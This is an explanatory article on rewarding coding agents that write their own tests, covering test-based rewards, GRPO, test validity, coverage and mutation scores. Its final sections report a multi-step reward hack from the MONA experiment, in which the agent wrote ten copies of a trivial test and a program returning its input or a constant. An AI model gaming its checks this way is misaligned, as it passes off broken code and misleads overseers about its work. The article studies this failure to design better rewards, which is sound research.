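# Rewarding coding agents that write their own tests

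## Tests as a reward, and agents that write them

A coding agent is a language model that writes and edits programs, runs them, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. For code, the scoring rule usually consists of tests. If nobody has supplied tests, the agent can write them first and then write a program that passes them, which programmers call test-driven development. The agent then writes some of the tests used to judge its own work, which makes it harder to decide what to reward.

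### Unit tests as a reward

A unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give for it, which is how *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a test case. For a function that decides whether a triangle is isosceles, meaning that at least two of its sides are equal, one test might pair the side lengths (3, 3, 5) with "true" and another might pair (2, 3, 4) with "false". To run a test, a computer calls the program on the input and compares what it returns with the expected output. Several tests for the same program make up a test suite. A program can pass a suite and still be incorrect. For example, a function that compares only the first two sides passes both tests above but wrongly returns "false" for (5, 3, 3).

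Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call reinforcement learning from unit tests a standard recipe for improving language models at code, and they set out the two rewards in common use. For a suite of $K$ tests, let $s_k$ be 1 if the program passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k .$$

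The pass-rate reward is $r$. The binary reward is 1 if $r = 1$ and 0 otherwise, so a program that fails one test in fifty gets 0. Both come from running the program, not from anyone's opinion of it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls execution the most faithful reward for code generation wherever test feedback exists. It names sparseness as the main difficulty, because every attempt at a hard problem may fail.

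Policy-gradient methods turn these rewards into training. A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write, and its parameters determine those probabilities. The method samples some answers, scores them, and shifts the parameters so that answers with better-than-expected rewards become more probable. "Better than expected" requires a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a second model of similar size to estimate one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. An answer with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

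$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. In the basic version every token of the answer (a word or piece of a word) gets that same advantage. If four programs pass 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of their tests, their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and training moves the model towards the first program and away from the last. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has nothing to teach.

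DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used GRPO with 16 answers per question and scored competition programs on predefined tests. The team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that the policy tends to exploit them during large-scale training. Tests look safer than learned reward models, at least when the policy does not write them itself.

There is little good evidence that partial credit helps with sparse rewards, though it should in principle. Li and colleagues compared a pass-rate reward with a binary one in four settings, covering three models and two policy-gradient algorithms. In three settings, the share of problems solved by a single sampled program differed by at most 0.3 percentage points; in the fourth, the binary reward was 2.2 points ahead. With 16 tries per problem, the binary reward was ahead in all four settings, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.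 They argue that the pass rate is a bad measure of how close a program is to being right, because a brute-force shortcut or code that overfits the suite can pass most tests, while a nearly correct program with one small bug may fail many. Neither reward reflects faults that the suite does not expose.

### Why agents write the tests

Good test suites are scarce. Even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per question, according to Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, and a flawed program that passes so few tests is rewarded as if it were correct. The number of tests varies widely between benchmarks. *CodeT* reports an average of 3.1 per problem in MBPP, a set of short crowd-sourced Python exercises, 7.8 in the hand-written HumanEval, and 203.7 in CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. Test quality is also a problem. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement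 Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the problems in the TACO dataset that had adequate test coverage and at least one Python solution that passed every test, which left 6,318 of 25,433, about a quarter.

Competition sites often keep their tests private, too. DeepSeek-AI collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder without the original tests, so it had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generate test inputs. The team then filtered the tests using a large stock of human submissions already sorted into correct and incorrect. It used the correct submissions to throw out bad tests, and kept subsets of the remaining tests that exposed flaws in the incorrect submissions.

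A new request comes with no such stock of tests. Chen and colleagues (2022) thought it unrealistic to expect users of a coding assistant to supply tests for every problem. Tests are also missing in test-time reinforcement learning, where a model continues training on the problem it is trying to solve. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out that a test reward is reliable only if the suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy, and that the target problem provides no such suite. The problem is worse for large or vague requests. Someone who asks for a booking system for a small clinic has probably never written down a list of inputs and outputs, and may not know what some of the outputs should be.

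### Three uses of self-written tests

The harm a bad test does depends on how it is used. Tests can supply the reward during training, help choose among finished programs, or let the agent check its own work in progress.

A faulty test used as a training reward does lasting damage because the error goes into the model's parameters. Model-written tests have still worked as a reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and tests, then used its tests as the reward for training a base model. The gains were competitive with those from trusted, human-labelled tests, but the result still depends partly on human tests because the test-writing model was itself trained using them. Xu and colleagues also trained one model in both roles but, more cautiously, scored its programs only on the dataset's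 own tests.

The older use of model-written tests is to choose among candidate programs. In the CodeT method, a model writes many programs and many tests for the same problem, and every program is run on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The final answer comes from the top group. On HumanEval, this raised the share of problems solved with a single submitted program from 47.0% to 65.8% for the strongest model tried. The method rests on the assumption that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways and so seldom agree by chance. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline, with up to 500 generated tests per problem.

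Selection works only as well as the tests do. Xu and colleagues sampled 16 programs per TACO problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and picked the one that passed the most tests written by the same model. Before training, this raised accuracy only from 5.63% to 5.78%. After they trained the model to write both tests and code, selection raised accuracy from 12.31% to 20.52%. They also prove that, for independently sampled tests, the chance of picking a wrong program shrinks exponentially as the number of tests grows, provided that tests expose each wrong program more often than they contain a wrong expected output. When that condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and more tests may not help.

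The third use, the agent's own check, is the most familiar, but there is little evidence that it helps. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. MiniMax M2 wrote new test files on 98.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 on 2.4%, yet GPT-5.2 resolved more tasks (71.8% against 61.0%). The researchers then changed the prompt for four of the models to encourage or discourage test writing. The number of resolved tasks changed by between 0 and 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that many of these tests check very little. The files contained more statements that print a value for the agent to inspect than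 assertions that a value is correct. When an agent uses a test file mainly to observe what its code does, a poor file wastes some effort or sends a repair in the wrong direction.

### The two-stage task

The problem of rewards is sharpest when self-written tests serve as the training reward and the same agent writes the code. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a compact version of this situation as a model of future settings in which overseers can only partly assess an agent's work and depend on the agent for part of the evaluation. Each run has two steps. In the test-writing stage the agent reads a request $q$ and produces a suite of tests

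$$T = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\},$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ the expected output. In the implementation stage it reads $q$ and $T$ and writes a program $c$. There is a reward $R_T$ for the tests and a reward $R_c$ for the code, and in its simplest form the code reward is the pass rate on the agent's own suite:

$$R_c(c, T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Whether the program really does what the request asked is a separate matter. To measure it, researchers keep a set $H$ of held-out tests, trusted tests that the agent neither writes nor sees, and compute the same pass rate on those. That number, $Q(c)$, stands for true quality.

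| Symbol | Meaning | In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | the request | a short Python problem in plain language |
| $T$ | the agent's tests | ten unit tests |
| $c$ | the agent's program | a Python solution |
| $R_T$ | reward for the tests | a language model's score for valid inputs and correct outputs, with small terms for format and number of tests; weight 0.1 relative to $R_c$ |
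| $R_c$ | reward for the code | share of $T$ that $c$ passes, less a small penalty for long code |
| $Q$ | true quality | pass rate on ten to twenty held-out tests per problem |

When the tests come from a dataset, $T$ is fixed before the agent starts, so the agent can raise $R_c$ only by writing a different program. In the two-stage task, the agent can also raise $R_c$ by writing a different $T$, such as an easier one. $Q$ does not depend on $T$, so $R_c$ can rise while $Q$ stays the same or falls.

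Held-out tests can reveal such a gap, but they are a finite suite, so $Q$ is an estimate. They also have to stay out of the reward, since an agent that trains on them may learn to fit them, and the researchers would then need a fresh set to measure the gap. Finally, someone has to write them, which an experimenter can arrange for a few hundred short exercises. A person who wants a booking system cannot arrange that, or would not need the agent's tests if they could.

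### Who vouches for T?

$R_c$ is meaningful only if someone or something other than the agent checks the tests. A person could read them, but human effort is scarce. Training often relies instead on a reference solution $c^*$, a program already trusted to be correct. A test passes the check if running $c^*$ on its input $x_i$ returns its expected output $y_i$. Xu and colleagues reward a test only if it passes this check. *Code-A1* keeps a test that has a wrong expected output and replaces that output with the one $c^*$ returned.

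A reference solution exists only for problems that somebody has already solved. This is not much of an obstacle in training, which can use old problems in the hope that the skill carries over to new ones. But a new request has no reference solution, and the remaining alternatives are weaker. Farquhar and colleagues have a second language model judge each test, but that model can be wrong. CodeT relies on agreement among sampled programs, which fails when the programs reflect the same misunderstanding of the request. A formal specification, a machine-readable statement of what the program must guarantee, could replace the tests, but someone would still have to confirm that it matches the request.

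Models often write incorrect tests, so their tests need to be checked before they are used as a reward. *REAgent* (2026) measured how often model-written tests for real software issues were correct. A test meant to reproduce the bug had to do so and then pass once the official fix was applied, while a test of existing behaviour had to pass both before and after the fix. When models wrote tests directly, without further guidance, 12.97% were correct on average. With the paper's own method, the average ranged from 23.44% to 46.41%, and correctness improved with more iterations. The paper also reports that even imperfect tests improved the repairs, which is encouraging if an agent uses them to check its work, but much less reassuring if they are the reward. Checking tests against the official fix, or any other reference solution, can catch tests that are wrong but not tests that are too weak.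 For example, ten tests of the isosceles function that all use triangles with three equal sides would pass this check, but a function that always returns "true" would pass all ten tests.

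## What makes a test suite good

Correct tests can still be too weak, as in the isosceles example. Judging a suite means checking whether the request allows each input, whether each expected output is right, how much the tests cover, and how many wrong programs they reject. A suite can do well on one of these criteria and poorly on the next.

### Four properties

A test is *valid* if the request allows its input. If the request is for a function that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order, [3, 1, 2] is a valid input and "hello" is not. A test is *correct* if its expected output is what the request requires for that input. A test that expects [1, 3, 2] for the input [3, 1, 2] is valid but incorrect.

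*Coverage* is how much of the program's code, or of the range of possible inputs, a suite exercises. Correct tests can cover very little. Suppose a sorting program immediately returns any list of fewer than two numbers unchanged. A test that inputs an empty list and expects an empty list back is correct, but it never reaches the code that sorts.

*Discriminating power* is the share of wrong programs that a suite rejects while accepting right ones. For a set $W$ of wrong programs and a suite $T$ that every right program passes,

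$$D(T) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[w \text{ fails at least one test in } T].$$

A test suite is good only if right programs pass it. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan et al., 2026) measures the share of accepted programs that pass a suite separately from the share of wrong programs that fail it. It calls the second number meaningless without the first, because a test with an arbitrary expected output can reject every program. For example, a sorting test whose expected output for [3, 1, 2] is [9, 9, 9] rejects every right program along with almost every wrong one.

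Validity and correctness are properties of individual tests, while coverage and discriminating power matter mostly for whole suites. Ten copies of a correct test are all correct, but together they exercise the same code and reject the same programs as one copy. Adding tests also makes it more likely that the suite contains an error. If each test independently had a 95% chance of being correct, a suite of ten would be free of errors only about 60% of the time, and a single incorrect test can make a correct program fail.

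Researchers do not use these words consistently. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls a test "invalid" if it fails on both the faulty and the repaired version of a program, which may happen because the test's expected output is wrong. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) calls a test "correct" if it compiles and runs without errors. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the definitions above. Its system looks for inputs that break programs submitted to coding contests, and an attack succeeds only if the input obeys the problem's constraints, a standard solution handles it, and the target program fails.

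### A sorting function and four wrong programs

A correct sorting function in Python needs only one line, which calls the built-in sort. The table compares it with four wrong programs on three valid and correct tests.

| Program | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] → [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | [3, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 3] | [2, 2, 1] → [1, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns the input unchanged | pass | fail | fail |
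| Always returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | pass | fail | fail |
| Sorts but drops duplicates | pass | pass | fail |
| Sorts in reverse | fail | fail | fail |

Suppose an agent submits ten copies of the first test. All ten are valid and correct, and they run the only line of the correct program, so line coverage is 100%. But the suite catches only one of the four wrong programs, the reversed sort, so its discriminating power is one quarter. The first test is an *easy test*, meaning that it is valid and correct but many wrong programs pass it. The other two tests together catch all four wrong programs.

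The input [2, 2, 1] catches all four wrong programs by itself, but [3, 1, 2] is still useful because it catches a fifth, which reverses the list without sorting it. That program turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2, 2] and passes, but it turns [3, 1, 2] into [2, 1, 3] and fails. Discriminating power is always relative to some set of wrong programs, and a suite that catches every program in one set may miss a mistake that nobody thought to include.

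A check against a reference solution accepts all three tests. So does a grader that checks only whether tests are valid and correct, which is mostly what the language model used by Farquhar and colleagues checks. Wang and colleagues, who trained one model to write both code and tests, also distinguish correct but "naive" tests from correct tests that incomplete code would fail. Formal specifications can be weak in the same way. For example, "the output is in ascending order" is true of every correct sorting program, but also of a program that always returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

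### The oracle problem

Someone who writes a test has to know the right output. Software engineers call the source of that knowledge an oracle, and *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Nasir U., 2026) describes the oracle problem as determining the correct expected outcome for a test. This is trivial for sorting, but it may be as hard as writing the program when the output is a timetable that must satisfy forty constraints.

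Models are much better at writing test inputs than at predicting the correct outputs. *Nexus* (2025) reports a manual analysis of incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote from plain-language descriptions. On each of seven benchmarks, about 80% or more of the errors were in the expected output. Liang and colleagues also found high error rates when they asked two small open models for tests of 114 contest problems. On inputs where three accepted programs all gave the same answer, the expected output matched that answer 27.79% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter model and 50.12% for a newer one with 9 billion. Each request produced at most three tests, but the accepted programs confirmed all of them for only 2.53% and 5.07% of requests, respectively. Stronger models should do better, but tests from models at this level are too unreliable to use as a reward.

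*Code-A1* replaces a test's wrong expected output with the reference solution's output, but this doesn't fix tests with invalid inputs. Suppose a problem guarantees a list with at least one number, and a test supplies an empty list. Many wrong programs print something different from the reference solution, so the test seems to catch them. But a correct program might also fail the test, because the problem doesn't specify what to do with an empty list.

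Liang and colleagues measured how much this can distort results. They took tests written by a model, mechanically altered the inputs to create more candidate tests, and used one accepted program as the oracle. The alterations appeared to raise the share of wrong programs caught by 10.58 to 13.38 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of problems. They then removed every selected test on which the other accepted programs failed or disagreed, and the gain shrank to between −1.47 and 2.18 points. Two doctoral students examined a sample of 300 removed inputs, and from their joint judgements the researchers estimate that 94.41% of all removed inputs were invalid and 3.60% were valid. A single reference solution therefore protects less well against invalid tests than it appears to, at least for problems with intricate input rules.

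A separate program called a validator can check the inputs. *AutoCode* (2025) uses one to stop correct programs from failing on malformed data. Validators contain mistakes too, so Shi and colleagues have their agent try to break its own validator with illegal inputs it should reject and unusual legal ones it should accept, then repair it. Human experts still had to step in on under 5% of problems, mostly the hardest ones.

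If the program already exists, a model can take the expected output from the code, but it then risks copying the code's mistakes. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. A function should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even when the program stores them as different types. The buggy version returned "false" for two copies of "abc" stored as different types. A model that saw this version wrote a test that expected "false", but when it saw the repaired version, it wrote a test that expected "true".

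Charoosaei and colleagues counted how often a model's tests enforce a fault, meaning that they pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct version. They planted faults in 145 past code changes to three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Like common test-generation tools, the procedure let the model revise each test until it passed on the code it was given, up to six times, which encouraged tests that enforced the fault. An agent that writes its tests before its code cannot copy a bug from the code, but it can still misread the request and make the same mistake in both.

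Human review is not a dependable oracle either. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that programmers are bad at judging model-written assertions and too confident in their judgments. One of its examples is an assertion for a function that should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion accepts every answer of "false", so a function that always returns "false" passes. It also skips pairs of equal numbers, so it wrongly rejects "true" for a list such as [2, 2]. Both flaws are easy to miss, even though the assertion is only one line long.

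### Coverage and mutation testing

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of its branches that they take, where a branch is one possible outcome of a decision such as an "if" statement. Measuring either requires a program, and the two-stage task has none until the implementation stage unless someone supplies a reference solution. A test runs the code before comparing the result, so a test with a wrong expected output still adds coverage.

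A test suite with high code coverage can still leave important kinds of input untested. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo et al., 2026) analysed 14,320 test files that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Among the files that ran successfully, the tests tried both truth values for true-or-false arguments more than 93% of the time on average. They tried a negative number in only 23.8% of the cases where one was applicable, a missing value in 34.8% and an empty text or list in 38.8%. They were even worse at checking error handling, detecting the change only about one time in ten when the researchers deleted the contents of exception-handling blocks. Models mostly test ordinary inputs that cause no errors, as human programmers often do.

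Mutation testing measures discriminating power more directly. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small planted fault, such as a changed constant or a reversed condition. The copies are called mutants, and a suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test that passes on the original fails on the mutant. The mutation score is

$$\mu(T) = \frac{\text{mutants that } T \text{ kills}}{\text{all mutants that differ in behaviour from the original}}.$$

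The mutation score's denominator leaves out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and rises by one at a time, a loop that stops when the counter equals 10 behaves the same as one that stops when it is at least 10, so no test can detect the change. No general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants, so researchers use approximate methods to find them.

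*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a date-checking function to show how mutants can reveal missing tests. For April, the function rejects any day below 1 or above 30, while a mutant also rejects day 1. Both versions correctly reject 0 April, so the mutant survives a test of that date. A test of 1 April kills the mutant because only the original function accepts it. Models often wrote the first kind of test and missed the second. For another exercise in the study, a model's tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of only 4%.

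A mutation score measures only how many planted faults the tests catch, and tools plant small faults, such as a changed condition or constant. A change like that is unlikely to turn a correct sort into one that drops duplicates. An agent could therefore write tests that kill every mutant but fail to catch code based on a misunderstanding of the request.

### How well coverage predicts fault detection

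*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs and measured how many mutants each suite killed. Suites with more coverage generally killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, controlling for size reduced it from above 0.8 to almost zero.

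Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, compared that result with those of three other well-known studies and found two pairs of contradictory conclusions, one about coverage and one about mutation scores. They argue that holding suite size fixed is a mistake, because size is partly a result of developers adding tests to increase coverage. In their own data on 231 real faults, detection rose with coverage, mutation score and the number of tests.

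In a large recent study of model-written tests, Zhao and colleagues give a more useful answer by separating two kinds of comparison. They collected 101,123 tests from 11 models, some run both with and without extended reasoning, for 318 Java methods with known real bugs. They counted a bug as detected if at least one test in a suite passed on the repaired method and failed on the buggy one.

| Comparison | Does coverage predict detection of real bugs? | Does mutation score? |
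|---|---|---|
| Between models, tests written from correct code | Strongly for branch coverage (correlation 0.86) | Strongly (0.86) |
| Within one model, tests written from correct code | Weakly (typically below 0.2) | Weakly |
| Tests written from buggy code | Weakly, in every comparison | Not applicable |

Models whose tests cover more branches tend to be better at finding bugs, but coverage is a poor guide to which of a single model's suites are better. The comparison between models rests on only 13 data points, though the result held in most checks with suites of equal size. The number of tests barely predicted mutation score, with a pooled correlation of about 0.03.

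The within-model result is more relevant to a training reward. GRPO compares several answers that one model gave to the same question, so a coverage reward would have to rank suites from the same model, which is where coverage was least informative. The analysis is only indirect evidence, because it compared random batches of 100 methods rather than different suites for the same method. Still, it gives little reason to expect that rewarding an agent for coverage would make its tests detect many more bugs.

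Averages can also mislead because many model-written suites never run. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that DeepSeek's suites failed to run for 75% to 93% of classes, but came close to 100% line coverage when they did run. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) avoids part of this problem by reporting the share of correct tests, line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score separately.

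### Predicting the scores without running the tests

Mutation testing is slow, since a tool may have to run the whole suite once for every mutant. In January 2026 Bruches and colleagues proposed RM-RF, a language model that evaluates a new test without running anything. It reads a source file, its existing tests and the new test, then predicts whether the new test will compile and run, whether it will increase line coverage, and whether it will kill additional mutants. The researchers built a dataset of 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go, ran the tests to get the true answers, and trained several models on most of the examples.

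The best model had 7 billion parameters. The researchers report its accuracy as F1 scores, which combine how often a prediction is right with how many of the true cases it finds; a perfect predictor scores 1. On validation examples from projects outside the training set, the model scored 0.69 for whether a test runs, 0.76 for coverage and 0.63 for mutants. Its average was 0.69, up from 0.59 before this training. On a separate set of recent projects, with tests written by six newer models, its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 depending on the language and what it was predicting. A 22-billion-parameter version made all its predictions in under three hours, while building and running everything took several days.

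RM-RF's aggregate results look better than its individual predictions because its errors largely cancel out in the total. Bruches and colleagues call a test useful if it runs and increases either coverage or the number of mutants killed. Running GPT-5's tests showed that 36% were useful, close to the 33% RM-RF predicted. But RM-RF predicted 41% for Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, where the true figure was 7%.

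The RM-RF paper does not test RM-RF as a reward in reinforcement learning, where errors as large as its would be risky. Training would favour tests that RM-RF overrates. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of this kind of exploitation. RM-RF also needs the source file as input, so it cannot score tests that an agent writes before any code exists.

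## Why the reward favours easy tests

In the two-stage task, an agent's tests affect its reward twice. The tests receive a score, and then the agent's code is judged against them. If the second effect outweighs the first, training pushes the agent towards tests that its code can easily pass, even if those tests reveal little about the code. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this in a test-writing experiment they had designed to look for it.

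### Hacks that need two steps

Farquhar and colleagues use "reward hacking" for cases where an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer would not want if they understood it. In a single-step reward hack, one bad action is enough, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief because users rate agreement highly. A *multi-step reward hack* is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to earn a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards in a run. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or some other response that it could react to, so writing ten tests is one step and writing the program is another.

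The same paper gives a simpler example, in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the run as soon as it detects a box going in. Because the agent earns a point for every box, it scores highest by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, but it lets the agent score a second time.

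Easy tests differ from three other faults that can let bad code pass:

- A wrong test has an expected output that contradicts the request, so a reference solution will expose it.
- An edited test is one that the agent changes after someone has fixed the suite, which is why *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, a 2025 paper, restores the original tests before scoring the code.
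- A hard-coded answer is a fault in the program, which recognises the tested inputs and returns the outputs that the tests expect.

### Why easy tests pay

The argument has three premises: training credits the tests with the reward the code earns later, easier tests increase that reward, and the score for the tests themselves does too little to offset the gain.

The premise about credit follows from how ordinary reinforcement learning works. It credits each step with its own reward and with all the rewards that come afterwards. If the test score has weight $w$ relative to the code score, the credit for the two stages is

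$$G_{\text{tests}} = w R_T + R_c, \qquad G_{\text{code}} = R_c .$$

The policy-gradient update makes a test suite more probable when $G_{\text{tests}}$, a sum that includes $R_c$, is above its baseline. Developers usually want later rewards to count, because this is how a game-playing agent learns moves that are rewarded twenty turns later. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove more generally that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control everything on a path from its action to a reward that counts in its return. Arrows in the diagram run from each action to the state it produces, from there to later states, and from each state to its reward, so these paths include all later states and rewards. In the two-stage task, one such path runs from the tests to the code's score.

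Easier tests increase $R_c$ because more programs pass them. This helps an agent most when its code is often wrong. Demanding tests are probably also more likely to contain mistakes, since their expected outputs are harder to work out. A correct program fails a mistaken test.

The test score could cancel this gain, but in the DeepMind experiment it had little power to do so. A language model gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The suite's score was the average, and the researchers deliberately left out coverage, so ten copies of one trivial, correct test could earn full marks. They also gave the test score a tenth of the code score's weight. A single wrong expected output among ten tests takes 0.007 off the weighted test score but 0.1 off the code score of a correct program. Most of the penalty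 for a mistaken test comes from the implementation stage, and the agent can avoid it by choosing inputs whose outputs are easy to predict.

Suppose the agent's code passes 60% of a demanding suite and 100% of an easy one, and the grader gives both suites full marks. Leaving the length penalty aside for now, the returns are

$$\text{demanding: } 0.1 \times 1 + 0.6 = 0.7, \qquad \text{easy: } 0.1 \times 1 + 1 = 1.1 .$$

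Even if the grader detected the easy tests and scored them zero, their return would fall only to 1.0, still well above 0.7. At this weight, the grader's score can change the return by at most 0.1, while the difference in pass rates changes it by 0.4.

More generally, let $g_d$ and $g_e$ be the grader's scores for the demanding and easy suites, and let $p_d$ and $p_e$ be the shares of each suite that the code passes. Demanding tests bring the higher return only if

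$$w\,(g_d - g_e) > p_e - p_d .$$

The table applies this to the same pass rates of 60% and 100%.

| Grader's score, demanding tests | Grader's score, easy tests | Return at $w = 0.1$, demanding | Return at $w = 0.1$, easy | Weight at which demanding tests win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | above 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.05 | above 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 1.09 | above 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.10 | none |
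| 0.9 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.10 | none |

If the grader gave easy tests no credit, a weight above 0.4, more than four times the one in the experiment, would reverse the result. If the grader scores both suites the same, no weight would reverse it. In the last row, the demanding tests contain a few mistakes and the easy ones contain none, so a higher weight increases the advantage of the easy tests.

The real grader was probably somewhere between these cases. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, told Filan (2025) in an interview that the grader probably had some preference for more comprehensive tests, although its instructions concerned correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. With a weight of 0.1, even a strong preference could not offset a difference of 0.4 in pass rates.

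The size of that difference depends on how good the agent's code is. If the code passed 95% of the demanding tests, switching to easy tests would raise the reward by only 0.05. Even at a weight of 0.1, a grader would outweigh that gain if it scored the easy suite more than half a point lower. The incentive to write easy tests is strongest on problems that the agent often gets wrong, which are also the problems where good tests would be most useful.

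Training may not find the easy tests, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the agent tries. But a suite slightly narrower than usual already tends to earn slightly more, so the agent can reach ten copies of a trivial test in small steps. Once it passes all its own tests on every attempt, returning to harder ones cannot raise its pass rate.

### The test-writing experiment

The problems came from MBPP, the set of short Python exercises. Farquhar and colleagues found that many of its tests were wrong and that some problems were too ambiguous for expert programmers to interpret. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the problems and produce new tests and solutions. For each problem, they sampled 20 solutions and grouped those that passed and failed the same tests. They kept the problem only if the largest group's share of the solutions was at least 50 percentage points higher than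 the next largest group's. They then had the model generate more problems in the same style and filtered those the same way. This produced 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation, each with its own held-out tests.

The held-out tests therefore rely on agreement among one model's solutions, much as CodeT does. This is less reliable than human checking, but probably adequate for exercises as simple as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles.

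The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model in the same family. The prompts for both stages required it to output a code block without any reasoning, so it had nowhere to write down a plan linking the two stages. If the stages came to work together, training had to be the cause.

A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the tests. The agent also earned up to 1 point, at the same weight of 0.1, for writing the ten tests requested. It lost 0.1 of a point for each test above or below ten, and it learned to write ten almost immediately. The length penalty took 0.002 off the code score for every character. The researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds.

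At the start, the agent's tests were usually correct but somewhat narrow, and its code contained obvious mistakes. For example, when asked for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, it wrote one that returned the larger.

After 300 to 400 training steps the code had improved, but the tests were already becoming narrower. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. Nine of the agent's ten test inputs were single words, and the tenth was empty. A program that capitalised only the first and last letter of the whole text would do as well on these tests as a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be an early sign of the hack, before it shows clearly in the training curves.

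By about 500 steps the hack was obvious. When asked for a function that sorts a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, with [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] as both the input and the expected output, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it settled on a more uniform strategy. It still repeated one test ten times, but its program now returned a constant. In Lindner's example, a counting problem, the test inputs an empty list and expects zero, and the program always returns zero. Returning a constant is more general than returning the input, because it works for almost any request once the agent has picked a single test case.

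The sorting example also shows how the two steps depend on each other. The program `return A` is eight characters shorter than `return sorted(A)`, so its length penalty is 0.016 lower. The table gives the return for each combination, assuming full marks from the grader and leaving out the points for the number of tests.

| Tests | Program uses `return sorted(A)` | Program uses `return A` |
|---|---|---|
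| Ten different unsorted lists | 1.016 | 0.032 |
| Ten copies of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | 1.016 | 1.032 |

Easy tests don't increase the reward for the correct program, and the shorter program, which doesn't sort correctly, loses almost all its reward under the demanding tests. With easy tests, the shorter program earns 0.016 more than the correct one. Since this gain is so small, the agent may well have learned the combination on other problems, where its honest attempts failed tests or needed much longer code.

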